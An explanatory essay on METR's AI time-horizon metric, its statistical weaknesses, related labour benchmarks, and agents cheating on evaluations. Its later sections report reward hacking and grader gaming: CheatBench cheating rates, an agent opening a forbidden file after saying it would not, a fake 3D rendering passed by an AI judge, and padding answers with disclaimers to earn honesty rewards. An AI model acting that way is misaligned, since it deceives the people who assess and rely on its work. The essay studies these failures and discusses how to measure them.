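METR's Time Horizon 1.1 made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, mostly because changing the tasks shifted the time-horizon estimates for individual models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and attributes this to the lack of a strict rule for choosing them. Poleg charts METR's later results for 26 models and gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

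In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more and noted that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

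### The small number of long tasks

During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours. The original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 online essay that argues people were reading far too much into the chart.

A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but solved none of the six tasks of two to four hours. Those six failures lowered the fitted curve and put its horizon at 59 minutes, even though it usually succeeded at tasks somewhat longer than that. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models for such contests because hacking skills are dangerous. If so, the 59-minute figure partly reflects Anthropic's caution, but this is a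 guess, since nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed and timed only five of the 31, and METR relied on estimates for the others. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

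Intervals this wide make the horizon a poor way to rank rival models. According to the note on METR's website, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

### How a lab could raise its horizon

*How to game the METR plot* describes how a lab could lengthen its model's measured time horizon without leaked questions. The HCAST paper lists the subject of each task, and many of the one-to-four-hour tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A lab could generate training data on these subjects or order it from data companies. Because there are so few tasks of this length, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

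The essay objects that METR tests the skills that labs already work on hardest, so a longer horizon may not carry over to other work. It doesn't accuse labs of working on those skills for the sake of the chart. OpenAI has openly said that it aims its Codex models at similar skills, and it has commercial reasons to do so.

Small changes in score can also produce large changes in the horizon. A reader of the essay notes that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved 66%, 70% and 75% of the original tasks. On that suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was about double GPT-5's and three times o3's. This is because the scale is logarithmic, and the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, a gain of about 7.5 percentage points would double the horizon.

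A five-point gain from targeted training, which would look modest in a table of percentages, can therefore look large on METR's chart. The chart magnifies gains from real progress in the same way. This may mislead readers, because the time a task takes people is not always a good measure of how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although higher-paid jobs should generally take people longer.

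### Whether the trend comes from the curve

The essay also claims that METR's formula makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. It recovers much the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a β fixed at 0.7, which suggests that knowing which tasks each model solved adds little information.

Several readers tested whether the exponential trend depends on the logistic curve. A METR employee replaced it with a cruder curve, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader, instead of fitting a single curve, estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and kept every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50%. He found a similar trend, with greater uncertainty.

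The METR employee attributed the exponential growth to the suite having tasks at every scale from seconds to hours and to models' overall scores rising at a fairly steady rate. That steady rise isn't built into the method, since the line would have gone flat if models had stopped solving new tasks for a year. The essay's author came to think that the choice of curve doesn't matter much, and said that the overlap between METR's subjects and the labs' priorities was the more serious problem.

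Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different fault in the curve. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and then rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

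### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Nathan Witkin makes a broader attack in *Against the METR graph*, concluding that the chart is beyond saving. His first objection is that the tasks are too tidy. METR says they rarely involve other people, scarce resources, changing surroundings or mistakes that can't be undone. It scored the tasks that take a minute or more for "messiness", and no model in its original results succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the models in those results are now old, so the 30% figure is no guide to current ones.

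Witkin also finds that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's original suite. Solutions were public for 11 of these groups, and for another ten only the tasks were public. Models may have seen some of this material in training, although he doesn't show that any model remembered an answer.

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin argues rewarded them for working slowly. But the fastest person on each task also earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time. With about three people per task, each had roughly a one-in-three chance of doubling their basic pay by hurrying, so the incentive to work slowly was weaker than he suggests.

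His evidence about expertise is stronger. METR compared its paid testers with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the work. Every horizon would be much shorter if it were measured against such experts.

If all the times were too long by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin doubts the error is uniform, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of a few minutes but four times too long for tasks of several hours. Growth would still be rapid and exponential, but the increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 would shrink from about 6.5 doublings to 4.5, and the doubling time over those 32 months would rise from about five months to seven.

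A reanalysis from November 2026 points the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less secure:

- Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28–47%.
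- A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Witkin's objections seriously weaken any claim that a model has a horizon of exactly five hours. They do much less to weaken the claim that horizons have grown quickly on tasks like these, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

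### When every test task can become training

In a note on METR's website, the author points out that a task with an automatic grader can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a problem that better timing can't fix. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR's tasks would have to be more realistic than the labs' own training environments, which the author says is hard.

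Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 software projects, each with a clear instruction and an automatic check. METR then writes a new task with the same two features and keeps it secret. The model has never seen the task but has had a lot of practice at similar ones. It has had less practice at jobs in which the customer is vague or two colleagues disagree. Its horizon on METR's tasks will probably grow faster than its ability to do ordinary office work, even if nobody at the lab has thought about METR.

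The November 2026 update includes tasks that are harder to turn into rewards. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results and judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A lab can run an automatic check millions of times during training but can't collect that many expert opinions. It could train a second model to imitate the experts, although the first model might learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the new tasks.

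### The dispute over publishing the chart

Some people who worry about AI risk would rather METR gave the measure less attention. In an online discussion, one of them wrote that long tasks in AI research were about the last thing he wanted labs to optimise for. An AI system that can pursue a goal for weeks is harder to supervise, and one that can do AI research might help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He added that labs could measure such abilities privately, but that a public comparison between companies seemed risky.

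A METR researcher replied that the labs already believed in recursive self-improvement and were openly aiming for it, while the public did not know that it might be possible within a few years. He thinks the chart mainly helps policymakers and the public catch up. METR had also tried to discourage a race, for instance by not publishing a leaderboard or colouring the points by company.

He then said what he would expect if the chart's main effect were to speed up the labs. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working independently. Large sales would depend on a model's time horizon. Public or leaked plans would include goals such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

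An essay from July 2026 argues that METR's chart can affect AI progress even without these signs. Its author, who had written one of METR's tasks, compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a pace they had to match, which helped make the prediction true. The essay quotes two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, who cited METR's chart in January 2026 as the exponential curve to bet on. If the chart brings labs more money, it can speed them up even if no lab trains for METR's tasks.

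A reader objected that the trend began before the chart. METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. Growth did speed up after publication, from a doubling about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Fithian's result makes the speedup more striking, because the earlier models had crossed the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But labs were expanding RLVR over the same period, which would also have sped up growth, and each rate is based on only two uncertain estimates.

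### Signs of a target by late 2026

No contract or company plan that depends on a METR horizon appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exist, since companies keep such documents private.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores" and that investors search METR's chart for signs that the boom is ending. This is a journalist's description, and it doesn't establish what either company trained for. The same article says that METR accepts free computing credits from the major labs but no money.

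OpenAI's launch material suggests that task length has not become a target. The eleven tests it featured for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 did not include METR's time horizon. The measure is inconvenient for advertising because METR decides which models to test, needs at least a week or two for each, and sometimes skips one. In May it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Since then, the best models have also been too strong for METR's task suite to distinguish between them, so a lab could hardly use the measure to claim first place.

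Other people have instead estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb in which every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates don't require anyone to run a long task, so a lab that trained for the short tests in the index would also raise its estimated horizon.

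The clearest change is that labs now report their own results by task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon.

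These charts use METR's unit but not its tasks, and OpenAI would want to know how much work its agents can take over even if METR had never existed. In the discussion about publishing the chart, an employee of a frontier lab said that his company cares about long tasks and AI research for its own reasons, not because of METR's benchmark. OpenAI says readers shouldn't take its figures as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. But a company that tracks success on four-to-eight-hour tasks every month could easily turn the figure into a goal. It would then be training models to do long tasks from its own researchers' work, which METR's suite only imitates.

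## Whether longer measured horizons mean better long work

METR measures its time horizon mostly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Customers with other kinds of work benefit from a longer horizon only if the underlying ability transfers to new subjects and to results that a person has to judge.

### Horizons outside software

In 2025 METR applied its method to other kinds of task. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software. In visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks or types like a person, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. A two-hour horizon in software would therefore correspond to one to three minutes in computer use. In a note on METR's website, one of the main authors attributes the gap partly to poor perception and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

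A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings. If computer-use horizons double every four to six months, as software horizons have, they will reach the 2025 software level after roughly two to three years.

Models have since become much better at some of this work. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82% in a November 2026 test of operating a web browser, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. These results don't include times for humans doing the same tasks, so they can't be used to update METR's ratio. Professional graphical software seems to have remained difficult for longer. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (July 2026) described opening and working with files in such software as among the things agents did worst. The gap has probably narrowed more for web pages than for programs such as 3D editors.

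### Freelance projects that people judge

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. By the professionals' own account, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

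An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about six projects.

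The reviewers agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, so they could have reached about that rate by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Their agreement will be more informative now that agents succeed more often.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a long measured horizon but a low automation rate. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, so it should succeed on about half of METR-style tasks that take 11.5 hours, the length of the median freelance project. It completed 4.17% of the freelance projects. Uncertainty about the horizon is too small to explain this gap. Even if the horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, a curve with a typical slope would predict success on about 30% of 11.5-hour tasks.

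Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. Many projects require 3D models, video or sound, which METR's tasks rarely involve. Reviewers also expect work as good as a professional's, while a METR task only requires a result that passes its check. 新智元 also reports that longer projects on this index were not harder for AI, although longer programming tasks generally are. If so, the index can't be used to estimate a time horizon.

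### How quickly the freelance results improved

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By October 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do passable work on about a fifth of the projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is about eight times the rate of a year earlier.

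Better models account for only part of the increase, because the researchers also improved the harness. According to 新智元, a second agent opened the files, checked them against the brief, and sent them back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Each agent had 24 hours and up to $50 to spend on a project, except Fable 5, which had $150 because its tokens cost more. The larger budget may therefore explain part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

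Fable 5's result also looked less certain at first because its early score of 16.1%, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, covered only 218 of the 240 projects. American export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models and then applied to newer ones. The judge ranked the models roughly correctly, but it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. A lab relying on this judge would have thought its agents could do about a fifth of the projects when the real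 figure was below a tenth.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that even these tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the index to go along with practical usefulness, but they don't think a high score would mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people, so the index doesn't measure skill at finding out what a client really wants. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

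### Work that starts with a pile of files

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, puts more weight on finding the relevant information. Its tasks come from 11 fields and are set in simulated workplaces. In one finance task, an investment fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis contrasts this with OpenAI's GDPval, which supplies every necessary detail in the prompt.

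A model has up to eight hours for each task and attempts it three times. Its score is its average success rate per attempt, with every field weighted equally. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

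These results conflict with METR's long horizons less directly than they seem to. The eight-hour limit applies to the model's running time, so a task could represent far more or far less than a day of human work. Safety filters also caused some of the failures by stopping models from doing the work. GPT-6 Astra would have come first without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters were active.

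A field in which every model scores zero is also hard to interpret. The tasks may be beyond current models, or the grading may reject acceptable work, as the hidden tests in SWE-bench often did. SemiAnalysis says it took tasks only from suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first attempt, but a well-made task can still have an unreasonable standard for success.

The suppliers are a more serious weakness for judging whether training carries over. All 14 are start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so a lab could buy practice tasks from the people who write the test. Zvi reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken a substantial lead on GDPx, with gains mostly in scientific fields. OpenAI released the model within weeks of the test's publication, so GDPx probably had little influence on its training, but OpenAI could have bought similar tasks earlier.

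### Reviews by maintainers and researchers

METR's review of AI fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests comes closest to comparing automatic and human grades of the same work. The sample was small and the tasks were mostly short, but maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. The tests had therefore passed some work that maintainers thought was unfinished. That work may still have been useful, since contributors can usually revise a change after a maintainer rejects it.

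Research is even harder to grade automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at research, and the authors may have been demanding judges because they had already answered the questions themselves. It is still interesting that the agents completed the engineering, since that is the part of research that most resembles METR's tasks and the labs' training environments.

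### Whether AI saves developers time

Even unfinished work can save a person time, so METR also measured speed. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks with the AI models of early 2025 than without AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of that time, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so an hour-long horizon did not guarantee that AI would help people who already knew their code well.

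That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up considerably. METR thinks the speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done. For these reasons, METR considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods.

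A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into time saved. According to the note on METR's website, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing parts of the work themselves. An agent that needs half as much help may fail in more complicated ways, so each correction could take longer. People would hand over some jobs only to an agent that succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliability at that level.

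### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How cheating is counted can change a measured horizon as much as a year or more of progress does. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it counted runs in which the model got its result by cheating.

Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest horizon. This is the safest rule for a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the runs as successes gives the highest horizon, which measures how well the model gets past METR's graders, whether or not it cheats. Leaving them out gives a horizon in between, which can still be too high if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks, because the remaining runs then cover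 easier tasks on average.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of how to count cheating makes as much difference as about 18 months of progress. Two of the values are far beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. When a model often cheats, readers can learn little from a chart of horizons unless it also gives the rule for counting cheating.

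### How often agents take a forbidden shortcut

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat on work outside METR's suite. Nine agents were given difficult assignments with an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the true coordinates. Trying to open or use the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not.

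The benchmark has ten categories, including unsolved mathematics, protein design, creative writing and work for business clients. In nine, the score is the percentage of runs or tasks in which the agent tries to cheat, whether or not it succeeds. The tenth measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimate towards the user's opinion or financial interest. The overall rate is the plain average of the ten scores. The table shows the overall rate and the scores for three categories.

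| Model | Overall | Mathematical research | Client work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
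| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it always took the shortcut in client work. Copying fixes from a project's history was a well-known problem by then, so OpenAI may have trained its models out of that habit without changing their general tendency to take shortcuts. If so, training against cheating has the same weakness as training for a benchmark, since the improvement is mostly limited to cases like those used in training. Alternatively, the software tasks could have been easier to solve honestly.

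Small changes to the test can change cheating rates a lot. Muse Spark's average over nine categories was 41.6% in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general one. In a chess task that Phan and colleagues adapted from another evaluation, cheating fell sharply after they changed one sentence about the opponent. Telling agents to do their own work usually helped but did not stop all of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told this. The rates therefore apply to these particular assignments, and a company can't use them to predict how often an agent will cheat in its office. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

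Some of the cheating was clearly not a misunderstanding. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but it opened the file with its next command.

Other tests found very different rates of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and they cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan published rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in December 2026. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counted actions such as tampering with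 the scorer. Its rate for the new Astra is far below CheatBench's 47% for the earlier version, but the tests differ too much to show how much OpenAI's training improved the model.

### What these habits suggest about training

An agent may cheat because rewards taught it to, because it read the assignment loosely, or because it copied the way people search for answers. Comparisons with older models give some reason to suspect the rewards. On 69 matched examples, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to use those they found. Labs expanded reinforcement learning between these generations, but they also changed many other things.

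More direct evidence comes from training. Phan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic rolled back a training run because its agents had started addressing reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In a separate experiment, researchers deliberately trained models in environments with exploitable flaws, and the agents attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests when doing so earned a higher reward. METR thought that the agents in a July 2026 security incident were mainly trying to understand how a scorer worked.

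Users have noticed milder forms of the same behaviour. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's opinion, based partly on a collection of mostly negative user reactions, but it is consistent with the gap between AI and human judgements of the freelance projects.

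### Skill that carries over and skill at passing checks

Practice on long, automatically graded tasks could teach a model to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes, which would help with almost any long job. It could also teach the model what graders accept. One training run can produce both kinds of learning, and both lengthen the model's measured horizon.

The freelance results are the best evidence that useful skill carries over to real work. Most of the projects are secret, cover subjects far from those in METR's suite, and have no automatic check that a lab could copy for training. If models had learned only to satisfy graders, their automation rate should have stayed near 2.5%, even if their horizons grew. AI's shift from slowing developers down to speeding them up is also evidence of this, because the developers had real work to finish and no reason to care about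 a benchmark.

But the carry-over is far from complete, since Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the freelance projects. If training had also rewarded models for getting past a check, we would expect to see the fake rendering, the agents' conduct in CheatBench and the wide range of horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such habits matter more on longer tasks, because someone who receives a week's worth of work can examine only a small part of it.

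Other findings fit both accounts. Long horizons in mathematics could reflect general reasoning or the ease of checking answers during training. The poor results in visual computer use are probably due largely to weak perception, which would limit both a model that plans well and one that does well on tests. Low scores on GDPx and the rejected research results could mean that agents lack judgement, or just that the work was harder.

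The two kinds of skill may also be difficult to separate in a model. An agent that explores its files thoroughly is more likely to find both the document a client forgot to mention and the answer key. This may be why the older models in CheatBench found fewer opportunities to cheat. It doesn't explain why they used fewer of those they found, which looks more like a change in what models are inclined to do.

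Evaluators could learn more by having people review long tasks that a program has marked as passed, for each new generation of models. If reviewers kept accepting the same share as horizons grew, the longer horizons would reflect usable work. A falling share would mean that models were improving faster at passing the check than at doing the job. The freelance projects give an early hint of such a fall, because the AI judge agreed with people about the older models but passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as they did. However, a judge tuned on weak work may just be bad at assessing better work, so the comparison would need a grader that stays reliable as models improve.
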